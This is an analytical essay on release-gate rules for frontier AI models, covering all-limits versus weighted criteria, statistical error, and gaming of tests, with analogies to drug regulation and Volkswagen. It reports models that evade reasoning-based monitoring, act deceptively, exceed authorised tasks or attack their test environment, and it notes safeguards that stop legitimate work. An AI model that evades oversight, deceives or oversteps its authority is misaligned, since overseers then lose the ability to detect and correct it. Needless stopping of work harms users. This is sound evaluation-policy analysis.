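Two days before the release, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described the safeguards the company now considered necessary. They had to stop malicious users from carrying out serious attacks, and to guard against a misaligned model by making misbehaviour unlikely and by detecting and containing it quickly. OpenAI therefore wanted both alignment and monitoring for this model, whereas version 2 would have let one substitute for the other. It concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release".

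Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on several criteria. In tests that used jailbreaks to seek forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also set traps in a simulated cybersecurity evaluation to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Without production safeguards, Sol attempted this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra also received about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

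Monitorability was worse in Astra than in Sol. In tests that pushed the models to evade monitoring, Astra's misbehaviour was harder to detect from its reasoning. Part of the halving in flags could therefore come from missed misbehaviour, if the monitors that raised them relied on the model's reasoning. The trap tests are more reassuring because they count attempts to reach the targets, whatever the model writes about its intentions.

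Astra itself refused fewer harmless requests than Sol, but OpenAI also added monitoring that can halt a task. It warned that the extra checks "can sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work", including defensive cybersecurity. Users of ChatGPT or Codex, its coding tool, may be able to review a paused action and continue, but a task running through the developer interface stops. OpenAI expected more disruption to legitimate work at launch than it ultimately wanted. It published no figure that combines needless refusals with interrupted tasks, so outsiders cannot tell whether Astra completes more legitimate work than Sol.

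Several rules could have led to this release. If OpenAI had a limit for monitorability and Astra stayed within it despite the decline, an all-limits rule would have allowed the release. If Astra missed the limit, OpenAI may have applied a compensatory rule and accepted the shortfall because the model misbehaved less often. OpenAI may also have measured and reported monitorability without making it a condition of release.

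OpenAI's explanation somewhat supports the compensatory reading. OpenAI says that the evidence of evasion came mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions overall. But mentioning this improvement alongside the evasion does not establish that the improvement allowed the release.

The decision shows that OpenAI did not require each new model to be at least as good as the previous one on every criterion, because that rule would have stopped Astra. OpenAI described the model as a "Pareto improvement", a gain with no loss, but only on two criteria, handling unsafe requests safely and not refusing harmless ones.

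### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Later that month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a more capable model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

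"Fell short of standards" sounds like a limit that strengths elsewhere could not offset. OpenAI had at least one such check by then, an alignment evaluation in its preparations for Astra that could block a model from internal use. In November, OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

A weighted score could also have led to the same decision if deception and breaches of authority counted heavily enough. A veto, which blocks a package only when a shortfall is very large, could have done so too. Greater capability might not have counted in the model's favour, since a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves.

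Outsiders cannot tell from these two decisions which rule OpenAI used, or whether it used the same one twice. Both decisions are consistent with an all-limits rule if the limit for monitorability was loose or did not exist, and with a weighted score if the weights were suitable. To find out, outsiders would need the limits as they stood before testing and the full risk profile of each model. A decision about a package like E, which narrowly misses one limit and is excellent otherwise, would be more informative, because releasing it would rule out a strict all-limits rule.

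### What outside reviewers found

One of Anthropic's overall judgements, in its August report, was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this judgement for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They tended to agree, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less trust in the safeguards or the alignment training.

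METR's reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

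If METR is right, limited capability was making up for weak evidence elsewhere. The total risk of a more capable successor with the same safeguards could therefore rise sharply, even if no safeguard got worse. A developer that had recorded the model's capabilities and whole risk profile, rather than only "low overall risk", could see which part of the argument was about to fail.

For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which followed in November, METR had access to much more non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Even a carefully defined capability threshold can leave doubt about whether a model has crossed it.

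Limits for mitigations are vaguer still. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)*, an assessment of twelve companies' frameworks, found this to be a common weakness. For example, in version 2 of its framework, OpenAI commits to choosing a way to measure how well each safeguard works and a level it must reach. The framework suggests measures, such as the time needed to fix a newly discovered jailbreak, but includes no levels, so readers can't tell which result would stop a release.

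The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that developers' frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* described risk thresholds as "often implicit" in what companies do, such as restricting access or delaying a release. When thresholds are implicit, outsiders have to infer them from companies' decisions, and the two Astra decisions are compatible with many different thresholds.

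### Why developers keep judgement in the process

Anthropic's main reason is that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which mitigations will be enough. Its first policy, from 2023, was stricter. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the 2023 policy specified the mitigations required at each capability level and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time.

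After a year, Anthropic listed the cases in which it had not followed the letter of this policy. In one, it finished a round of evaluations three days late, which gave its staff time to test the model's capabilities better. The company concluded that the policy needed more flexibility, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). By February 2026, Anthropic was finding one of its thresholds for automated AI research hard to apply. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but wrote that reaching this conclusion required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

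Competition is another reason. When Anthropic rewrote the policy that month, it argued that the world could become less safe if a careful developer paused while others continued with weaker protections. On this view, whether a risk is worth taking depends partly on what other companies do, and a fixed limit cannot account for that. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the rewrite, predicted that the move away from "hard commitments" would upset some people. It added that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, so the earlier limits were less binding than they looked.

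OpenAI emphasises the quality of the evidence. Its Safety Advisory Group considers how robust a test's method is as well as the score. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes using fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits together because each has blind spots. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. But it thinks matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

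These are good reasons to use judgement when interpreting evidence, since it would be foolish to reject a model over one bad score from a broken test. They are weaker reasons for leaving the rule for combining safety criteria unstated. A company could decide in advance that no improvement in refusals will justify a loss of monitorability beyond a set amount, and still use judgement about whether the loss is real.

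Anthropic acknowledges that flexibility has a drawback, since one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. The third parties would also have to decide when reducing one risk can justify increasing another.

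## Requiring every limit to be met

The strictest answer is the all-limits rule, under which reducing one risk never justifies exceeding the limit on another. Suppose a package has the values $x_1, \dots, x_m$ on $m$ criteria, where lower is better, and the limits are $L_1, \dots, L_m$. The package passes if

$$x_i \le L_i \quad \text{for every } i = 1, \dots, m.$$

Requiring every limit to be met is the same as requiring the largest of the ratios $x_i / L_i$ to be at most 1, so the verdict depends only on the criterion where the package does worst relative to the limit. For package D in the invented example, that criterion is legitimate work refused or stopped, with a ratio of 5.8/6, or 0.97. For package E it is monitoring, with a ratio of 21/20, or 1.05, so E would fail even if its harmful compliance fell to zero.

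### Advantages of the rule

An outsider who has the limits and the test results can quickly check the verdict. Nobody has to decide how many points of harmful compliance a point of monitorability is worth, and a developer can't use a low refusal rate to excuse weak protection against bioweapons. Each package also passes or fails on its own results. D passes whether or not E exists, so a developer gains nothing by presenting a bad package next to a worse one.

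When a system fails to meet a limit, the developer also learns what to fix. In *Epilogue*, Rogers and Ricker (2006) made this point about school examinations. Examination researchers call a rule conjunctive if candidates must pass every part, and compensatory if a strong part can make up for a weak one. Rogers and Ricker thought conjunctive rules were more diagnostic, and suitable where candidates need to be competent in every area. They also expected more candidates to fail under conjunctive rules, and wondered whether parents and policymakers would accept that.

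### When no package passes

Because mitigations interact, a developer may be able to meet each limit separately but not all of them together. Suppose the developer can change only the amount of refusal training, from A's level to B's, and that both rates change linearly. At a fraction $t$ of the way from A to B, the harmful compliance rate is $9 - 6t$ percent, and the share of legitimate work refused or stopped is $2 + 7t$ percent. Reducing harmful compliance to 5% requires $t$ to be at least 0.67, but keeping the share of legitimate work refused or stopped to 6% requires $t$ to be at most 0.57, so no amount of refusal training meets both limits.

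D avoids this by also using other measures. Without D, each of the four limits would still be met by at least one package, but no package would meet all four.

If no package of mitigations meets every limit, releasing nothing may be the right decision, because none of the packages is safe enough. But the problem may also lie in the limits, if separate teams chose them without checking that they were compatible. The result is the same in both cases, so the developer has to investigate which one applies. If it loosens a limit, it must choose which one, and that means weighing one risk against another after all.

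### Near misses and narrow passes

The rule treats a package that misses a limit by one point the same as one that misses it by ten, so E and C both fail on monitoring. It also gives no credit for being far inside a limit. If the developer releases D because E failed, it gains two points on monitoring but accepts 3.8 more points of harmful compliance, 1.4 more of exceeded authority and 2.8 more of legitimate work refused or stopped. That would make sense if something much worse happened once a monitor missed more than 20% of misbehaviour, but most limits are round numbers in a range where harm increases gradually.

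Surgical training provides a real case of many near misses. *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence* describes an examination that 13 trainees took, with eight stations that each tested a different operation. Nine trainees passed under a rule based only on the total score. The pass rate was the same under a rule that also required them to pass at least half the stations. Only one trainee passed all eight. All the senior trainees passed under either of the milder rules, so requiring a pass at every station would have failed nearly all of them. Thirteen people is a tiny sample, but the result is what one would expect when competent people each have a weak spot.

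The rule can also be too lenient, because many small permitted risks can add up to a large one. If a developer allows each of ten independent dangers a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or 9.6% a year. With twenty such dangers, it is 18%. A package that meets every limit passes, however many limits there are, unless the developer also caps the total risk.

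### What measurement error does to D and E

So far the example has treated every test result as exact. The developer estimated the share of misbehaviour that the monitor misses from 400 staged cases, and a different 400 would have given a somewhat different answer. For a measured rate $\hat p$ and $n$ independent cases, the usual 95% margin is

$$\pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{\hat p (1 - \hat p)}{n}}.$$

That is 3.8 points for D and 4.0 for E, so D's true rate could plausibly be from 15% to 23%, and E's from 17% to 25%.

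Suppose the true rates are exactly 19% for D and 21% for E. If the developer repeated the test with fresh cases, D would exceed the monitoring limit about 28% of the time, and E would meet it about 34% of the time. Both would happen in roughly one repeat out of eleven.

A cautious developer could demand stronger evidence by requiring the one-sided 95% upper bound to be within the limit. This bound is the measured rate plus 1.645 standard errors, and it lies above the true rate in about 95% of tests. D's upper bound is 22.2%, so D fails too, and the developer has no package to release.

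D could pass with more testing, but if it kept scoring 19%, the developer would need about 4,200 staged cases to bring the upper bound down to 20%. D's margin on exceeding authority is only 0.1 points, and confirming it would take about 50,000 agent tasks. E has much more room on everything except monitoring. With 400 tests per criterion, E's results would show that it meets three of the four limits, while D's would not show that it meets any. A developer that tunes a package to sit just inside its limits will need a very large number of tests to demonstrate compliance.

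Rare failures are harder still. Suppose a developer runs $n$ independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The rule of three in statistics says that if n trials produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. So 150 tasks without a breach are enough to show that a model exceeds its authority in fewer than 2% of tasks. Showing that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 tasks takes 30,000 tasks without one. Showing that an aircraft meets aviation's limit of one failure in a billion flight-hours would take three billion hours without a failure, so nobody establishes that limit by test flights alone. These numbers assume that the trials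 are independent and resemble real use. A developer learns much less from 30,000 rewordings of one request than from 30,000 different requests.

### Establishing that every limit is met

When a system must meet every limit to pass, the statistical test for each limit doesn't have to be made stricter to account for the number of tests. That correction is usually needed because every extra test is another chance of a false positive. Berger (1980) showed this in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* for a buyer deciding whether to accept a product. His example was upholstery fabric, which had to meet nine American standards for properties such as strength, colourfastness and flammability.

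Berger's starting assumption, or null hypothesis, is that the product fails at least one standard. The buyer tests each standard separately, allowing a chance $\alpha$ of wrongly concluding that the product meets it, and accepts the product only if it passes every test. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. The proof takes two lines. Suppose the product really fails standard $i$. To be accepted it has to pass all the tests, including test $i$, so

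$$P(\text{passes every test}) \le P(\text{passes test } i) \le \alpha.$$

If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing a bad product, the whole procedure has at most a 5% chance too, even if the tests aren't independent. This matters for AI models because jailbreak resistance, refusals and monitorability may be related in ways that nobody can model well.

The chance of wrongly accepting a product is highest when it only just fails one standard and is very good on the others. Berger explained that a product with many faults is easy to catch, but only one test can reject a product with one slight fault. E has this kind of profile. If its true miss rate is just over 20%, only the monitoring test can reject it.

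Requiring a model to meet every limit also means rejecting more safe models. If a safe model has a 90% chance of passing each of eight independent tests, it has only a 43% chance of passing all eight, since $0.9^8 = 0.43$. To give it a 90% chance overall, the developer would have to raise its chance on each test to 98.7%, usually by running more trials. Fewer safe models are rejected when the tests tend to pass and fail the same models.

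Better statistics can recover some of the loss. Berger drew on a 1952 theorem by the statistician Erich Lehmann, which shows that under certain conditions the test wrongly rejects good products as rarely as any test that never penalises a better result. Tests outside that class can do better. In *Uniformly More Powerful, One-Sided Tests for Hypotheses About Linear Inequalities*, Liu and Berger (1993) constructed a test that accepts good products more often than the standard likelihood ratio test, with the same maximum chance of accepting a bad one. It requires normally distributed measurements with known variances and correlations, which a developer testing a new model seldom has.

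### How drug regulators handle the same problem

Drug regulators have long experience with this trade-off. For some diseases, a drug company has to show that its drug works on two or more outcomes, called co-primary endpoints. A migraine drug, for instance, may have to increase both the share of patients free of pain after two hours and the share free of their most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea.

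According to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), a useless drug with a 2.5% chance of succeeding on each of ten independent endpoints would have about a 22% chance of passing if success on any one were enough. Requiring success on every endpoint avoids this problem, for the reason Berger gave. But a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit on each of two independent endpoints has only a 64% chance of detecting both.

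Some people have suggested relaxing the test for each endpoint to compensate, for example from a 5% significance level to 6% or 7%. The FDA rejects this because every co-primary endpoint is meant to establish something essential about the drug. It recommends larger trials instead. If a larger trial has a 90% chance of success on each of two endpoints, the chance of succeeding on both is back to about 80%. The agency also advises companies to think carefully before using more than two co-primary endpoints, unless the others are clinically very important.

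A trial can also combine the outcomes within each patient. A migraine trial can count a patient as a success only if both the pain and the other symptom have gone, which leaves one test instead of two. Similarly, a developer could count an agent task as a success only if the model finished it without exceeding its authority. This works only if each patient or task yields both outcomes. Staged misbehaviour and harmful requests come from different test sets, so the developer cannot combine them this way.

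### Error rates in examinations

Examiners have studied how often conjunctive and compensatory rules lead to wrong decisions. Because a student's true ability is unknown, Yocarini (2019), in *Testing in Higher Education*, used simulated students, guided by the grades of Dutch first-year psychology students. Each simulated student had a true score for each of eight or twelve courses, and test scores that differed from the true scores by chance. Grades ran from 1 to 10. The conjunctive rule required the pass mark in every course, while the compensatory rule required only that the average grade reach the pass mark.

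| Pass mark | Rule | Qualified students who fail | Unqualified students who pass | All students misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | Conjunctive | 31% | 21% | 24% |
| 5.5 | Compensatory | 2% | 62% | 6% |
| 6.0 | Conjunctive | 37% | 14% | 17% |
| 6.0 | Compensatory | 3% | 55% | 14% |
| 6.5 | Conjunctive | 42% | 7% | 10% |
| 6.5 | Compensatory | 5% | 44% | 23% |

At every pass mark, the conjunctive rule fails many more of the qualified students and passes far fewer of the unqualified ones. The last column depends heavily on how many students are qualified. At a pass mark of 6.5, few simulated students truly reach the mark in every course, so the conjunctive rule classifies 90% of students correctly even though it fails 42% of the qualified ones. A developer that reported only its gate's overall accuracy could hide a similarly high rate of wrong rejections.

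The table also defines "qualified" differently for each rule. Under the conjunctive rule, a student is qualified if their true score is at or above the mark in every course. Under the compensatory rule, only their true average has to be at or above the mark. The table therefore shows how well each rule achieves its own aim, not which aim is better. The figures are averages over many simulated settings. Most of these settings allowed students to retake failed tests, which raised the share of unqualified students who passed.

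*The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components* (Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger, 2015) analyses a medical examination in Heidelberg in which 147 students had to pass two written papers and a practical test. It estimates from the scores and the reliability of each part that 3.5% of competent students would fail overall, compared with at most 2% on any single part. About 17% of the students who fell short in at least one subject would still pass all three.

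Only about 2% of the students were below standard, so most of those who failed were competent. The researchers estimated that 36% of the failures were deserved. Likewise, if nearly every package that reaches a release gate is safe, most of the gate's rejections will be mistakes, whereas most will be correct if many packages are unsafe. Developers don't know which case applies because nobody observes a model's true risk.

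As the number of limits grows, more candidates fall close to at least one of them. In *The Importance of Thinking Multivariately When Setting Subscale Cutoff Scores*, Kroc and Olvera Astivia (2021) imagined a test that people pass if they score no lower than one standard deviation below average. They called a result unreliable if it was within 0.2 standard deviations of that cutoff. About 9% of people had unreliable results with one scale and about 16% with two uncorrelated scales, but only 10% with two strongly correlated scales.

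Under the same assumptions, 6% of people who pass a single scale have a score that close to the cut-off, rising to 41% with at least one such score among people who pass eight uncorrelated scales. Kroc and Olvera Astivia recommend choosing cut-offs jointly, taking the correlations into account. The same advice would suit a developer whose teams each set the limit for a different danger.

*Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals* notes that health care educators often believe strongly that students should pass every paper, although compensatory marking tends to be more reliable. The educators have a point, because a reliable average does not protect patients from a dentist who is good overall but poor at anaesthesia.

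### When a false rejection is the cheaper mistake

Defenders of the all-limits rule can accept these error rates and reply that wrongly passing is worse than wrongly failing. Möltner and colleagues point out that in the Heidelberg case, wrongly failing a student leads to lost time and extra work, but wrongly passing one could endanger patients. Similarly, a developer that wrongly rejects a package can improve it and try again next month, but releasing one wrongly may help somebody start an epidemic.

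Suppose that releasing an unsafe package costs $H$, that rejecting a safe one costs $C$, and that the package has a probability $p$ of being unsafe. Releasing it has the lower expected cost only if

$$pH < (1-p)C, \quad \text{or} \quad p < \frac{C}{C+H}.$$

If a wrong release is 100 times as bad as a wrong rejection, the developer should release the package only when the chance that it is unsafe is below about 1%. In that case, a gate that rejects half of all safe packages could still be worth using.

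The argument for requiring every limit to be met is strongest when the harm is severe and irreversible and the developer can wait safely, for instance by keeping its current model in service. It also depends on rejections being upheld, because the requirement protects nobody if the developer can rerun the tests on the same package until it passes.

The argument is much weaker for a limit on refusing legitimate work. A package that refuses 6.1% of such work instead of 6% will not cause an epidemic, and holding it back may leave a hospital without help during an attack. Some licensing examinations similarly distinguish serious errors from ordinary ones. *An Empirical Evaluation of Using Domain Critical Errors in a Performance Assessment* (2017) describes a US medical licensing test that gave critical errors extra weight and negative points.

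The argument also does not justify choosing D over E. It applies only if rejecting a package delays release, but here the developer rejects E and releases D, which complies with almost five times as many harmful requests. If E was the safer package, this false rejection has increased the risk of the harm that the strict limits were meant to prevent.

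## How separate limits can be gamed

Package D passes all four limits by tiny margins, and a developer could design such a package on purpose. With separate limits, the developer knows exactly how much risk it may take on each criterion and usually which test will measure it. It also tends to run the tests itself, so it can aim to pass them instead of making the package safe. It can take as much risk as each limit allows, test different configurations, retest until it passes, choose weak tests, or shift risk to an area that no limit covers.

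### Why effort follows the measurements

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an employer who can measure only some of a worker's tasks. One of their examples was a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but critics expected them to drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Similarly, factory workers paid per item may make more items of lower quality, or wear out the machines they share.

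Suppose the employer can measure the teaching of basic skills perfectly but cannot measure the teaching of higher-order skills, some of which teachers do without a bonus. The best bonus for each unit of measured teaching is then

$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}.$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. $C_{12}$ is how much harder extra effort on one task makes further effort on the other, and $C_{22}$ is how much harder extra effort on the unmeasured task makes further effort on that same task. If both tasks draw on the same hours, the ratio $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is 1, and if they are also equally valuable, the best bonus is zero. If work on one task makes the other easier, $C_{12}$ is negative and the best bonus is larger than $B_1$.

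For an AI developer, this suggests that pressure to meet a measured limit does the most damage when it takes staff time away from risks that nobody measures. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, it is also better to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A developer could do this by having a team with no release target look for risks that the criteria leave out.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the more general idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target.

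### Using up slack

A developer gains nothing from improving a package that is already within its limits. Suppose an early version of D complied with 3% of harmful requests and its monitor missed 12% of staged misbehaviour. Monitoring uses computing power and refusals annoy customers, so the developer trims the monitor and loosens the refusal training until the figures rise to 4.8% and 19%, which are still within the limits.

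Whether this counts as gaming is debatable. If each limit marks an acceptable risk, the developer has only used the risk it was allowed. But a team that set one limit may have assumed that packages would usually be well within the others, and may not have considered whether a package close to all four limits was acceptable.

Drug manufacturers have a partial solution. In the examples in FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), a drug passes if it contains between 90% and 110% of the stated amount of active ingredient, but manufacturers must formulate each batch to contain at least 100%. The FDA also advises caution about releasing a batch with a low result that still passes. An AI developer could likewise aim for a miss rate of 12%, keep the limit at 20%, and have to justify any release with a miss rate between the two. This helps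 only if someone reads the justification and can reject it.

### A different configuration for each test

Suppose adding a strict filter to package A would reduce harmful compliance from 9% to 4%, but increase the share of legitimate work refused or stopped from 2% to 8%. If the developer measures harmful compliance with the filter on and refusals with it off, it can report 4% and 2%, both within the limits. No user gets that combination, and package A breaks one of the limits with the filter either on or off.

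Volkswagen did something similar with about 590,000 diesel cars sold in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, which had software that detected official emissions tests. According to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the software turned the emissions controls fully on only during a test. On the road, cars with 2-litre engines emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and those with 3-litre engines emitted up to nine times the permitted amount, according to EPA's *Frequent Questions about Volkswagen Violations*. Nitrogen oxides contribute to asthma attacks and other illnesses.

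Volkswagen faced an engineering conflict between reducing nitrogen oxides and reducing soot. The Congressional Research Service's *Volkswagen, Defeat Devices, and the Clean Air Act* (2016) explains that diesel engine designs that reduce one often produce more of the other. Manufacturers can instead remove nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. One device traps them, but it needs regular injections of extra fuel to clean it, which worsens fuel economy. Another system adds a urea solution to the exhaust, but it needs space for a tank and a pump.

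In its 2017 plea agreement with the Department of Justice, Volkswagen admitted that supervisors had realised they could not design a diesel engine that both met the new US emissions limits and attracted enough buyers. For the 3-litre cars, engineers at its subsidiary Audi made the software use less of the urea solution that cleans the exhaust on the road than in regulators' tests. Using as much on the road would have meant a larger tank, a smaller boot and more frequent servicing.

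Other manufacturers could meet the limits. A BMW diesel did so in the West Virginia University road tests that alerted regulators to the problem. Fixing Volkswagen's existing cars was harder. In 2017 EPA approved new software and a new catalyst for many of the 2-litre models, and Volkswagen had to tell owners about any change in fuel economy. But some of the older 3-litre cars could not meet the original standard without becoming less reliable or durable.

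The software could recognise a test because regulators used standard, published driving patterns. Manufacturers had exploited this before. EPA had earlier settled with seven companies that had sold 1.3 million heavy-duty diesel engines that passed the test but turned off emission controls on highways. According to DieselNet, those engines switched to modes that saved fuel but produced more nitrogen oxides. During the Volkswagen investigation, EPA also found about a million petrol cars whose gear changes sometimes improved fuel economy in the test but not in normal driving.

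A week after announcing the first diesel violations, the EPA added screening for software that lowers emissions only during tests. An AI developer can prevent the simplest version of this problem by choosing one set of mitigations before testing and using it for every criterion. An outside evaluator should also test the system that customers get, using requests that look like ordinary use.

### Retesting until a pass

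If a test is noisy, a developer can pass it by repeating it. A package with a 20% chance of passing will pass at least once in five tries with probability

$$1 - 0.8^5 = 0.67.$$

In the invented example, a package whose monitor has a true miss rate of about 22% has roughly this chance of passing a test with 400 staged cases. If E's true miss rate is 21%, it has a 34% chance of passing each test and an 87% chance of passing at least one of five tests.

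The FDA calls retesting a product until it passes "testing into compliance" and considers it unscientific. It wants manufacturers to set the maximum number of retests in advance and report all results, including failures. It allows retests to outweigh a failure in some cases. In one of its examples, a drug that must measure at least 90% first measures 89.5%, but seven retests give about 99% and a full investigation finds no production fault. The manufacturer might then release the batch. In another example, the results are 89%, 90% and 91%. Their average just meets the minimum, but the FDA says the retests tend to confirm the original failure.

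An AI developer could combine all its runs into one result. With five runs of 400 cases, E's chance of scoring 20% or less across all 2,000 cases is about 14%, compared with 87% if the developer can pick its best run.

AI developers have had a similar opportunity on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Developers can test unreleased versions privately before choosing which to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including a separate leaderboard for vision. Google had tested 10. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also has models on the leaderboard.

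They could not see the private variants' scores, so they estimated the benefit by simulation. The paper gives two inconsistent figures, about 50 points from testing 20 variants and about 100 points from testing only 10. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 is 1.87. The 50-point gain therefore implies a standard deviation of about 27 points, and the 100-point gain about 65.

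Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would disappear as new votes came in. Arena also said that any provider could test several variants, subject to capacity.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model to Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly objected that the margins of error, about 20 points on each score, overlapped, but a developer that can choose to publish only the higher score benefits from this noise. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

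Arena argued that helping developers find their best models is good. That is true if the winning variant really is better, in which case its advantage will persist in new votes. Under its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena still lets developers test several variants privately, but it marks the score of any variant they release as preliminary until the variant has enough new votes.

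The developer should choose among candidate packages using one set of test cases, then test the chosen package before release on fresh cases that were not used to choose it. By the time data arrives from after release, the harm may already have happened.

### Choosing tests and redefining risks

A developer that knows its package's weakness can choose a test that misses it. For example, it can test direct requests for private information when the real danger is a data-extraction attack. It can also train the model on material that resembles the test. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test with similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks.

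Arena replied that ArenaHard, which uses a language model to judge answers to 500 fixed questions, does not represent its live leaderboard. But many safety tests also use fixed prompts and automated judges, so the result may be more relevant to release gates than to Arena. A developer could reduce the problem by letting outsiders choose some of the tests and keep them secret until the package is final.

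Changing a definition can improve a result without changing the model. If the developer decides that a model may use any password it finds on the computer, package A's 3% for exceeding authority could fall below the 2% limit. Similarly, a model that gives useless answers instead of refusing will seem to refuse less often, unless the test counts those answers as refusals.

Risk can also shift to an area that no limit covers. Package C, whose misbehaviour is harder to detect, would pass if the gate had no monitoring limit.

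US car regulation once had a legal version of this loophole, since diesel cars were allowed to emit more nitrogen oxides than petrol cars. In 1999 the EPA adopted a "fuel neutral" approach, which applied the same standards whatever fuel a car used. An AI developer could similarly define its criteria by the harm, so that help with a cyberattack counts whether the model explains the attack in a chat or carries it out as an agent. When a definition has to change, the developer can score both the old and new packages under both definitions to see how much of an apparent improvement comes from the new wording.

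### The same drift without intent

Volkswagen's cheating was deliberate. According to the plea agreement, engineers objected to the software in 2006, but a supervisor decided to continue and told them, in effect, not to get caught. Neither this fraud nor the leaderboard study shows a frontier AI developer gaming a gate for catastrophic risk, because Volkswagen was trying to sell cars and Arena ranks models by user preference.

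An AI developer could get similarly misleading results without anyone intending to cheat. Suppose a team changes a package each time it fails and then tests it again. If the changes do nothing and each version has a 20% chance of passing, there is an 89% chance that at least one of the first ten versions passes. The team may then believe that its last change fixed the problem. Slack can also disappear unintentionally if several engineers each relax a measure slightly and check only that the package still passes.

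Fresh test cases and a fixed number of retests help regardless of the developer's motives. Penalties mainly deter deliberate cheating. A dishonest developer may also hide failed runs, so outside reviewers need access to the original test logs as well as the results the developer chooses to report.

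## Weighted sums and Pareto comparison

Even with honest measurements, the all-limits rule rejects package E for missing the monitoring limit by one point and gives it no credit for beating D on everything else. A weighted sum gives credit for every improvement. The simplest version divides each result by its limit and adds the four ratios. A package that exactly meets all four limits scores 4, and lower scores are better.

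| Package | Harmful compliance | Missed misbehaviour | Exceeded authority | Legitimate work refused or stopped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.20 | 1.05 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| C | 0.80 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 3.63 |
| D | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 3.83 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 4.05 |
| A | 1.80 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 0.33 | 4.23 |

E wins easily. C exceeds the monitoring limit by half, but its other three results make up for that, so it also beats D, the only package within every limit.

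Equal weights make one point of harmful compliance count as much as four points of missed misbehaviour. Nobody chose that rate; it follows from the limits of 5% and 20%. Changing one limit therefore also changes how much its criterion counts relative to all the others. If the developer tightened the monitoring limit from 20% to 10%, every monitoring ratio would double and D would overtake C, with a score of 4.78 to C's 5.13.

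### Weights as exchange rates

Decision analysts choose these rates deliberately. A UK government manual from 2009, *Multi-criteria analysis*, credits Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* with making the theory usable in practice. The simplest model in this tradition is the additive value function,

$$V(a) = \sum_j w_j\, v_j(a),$$

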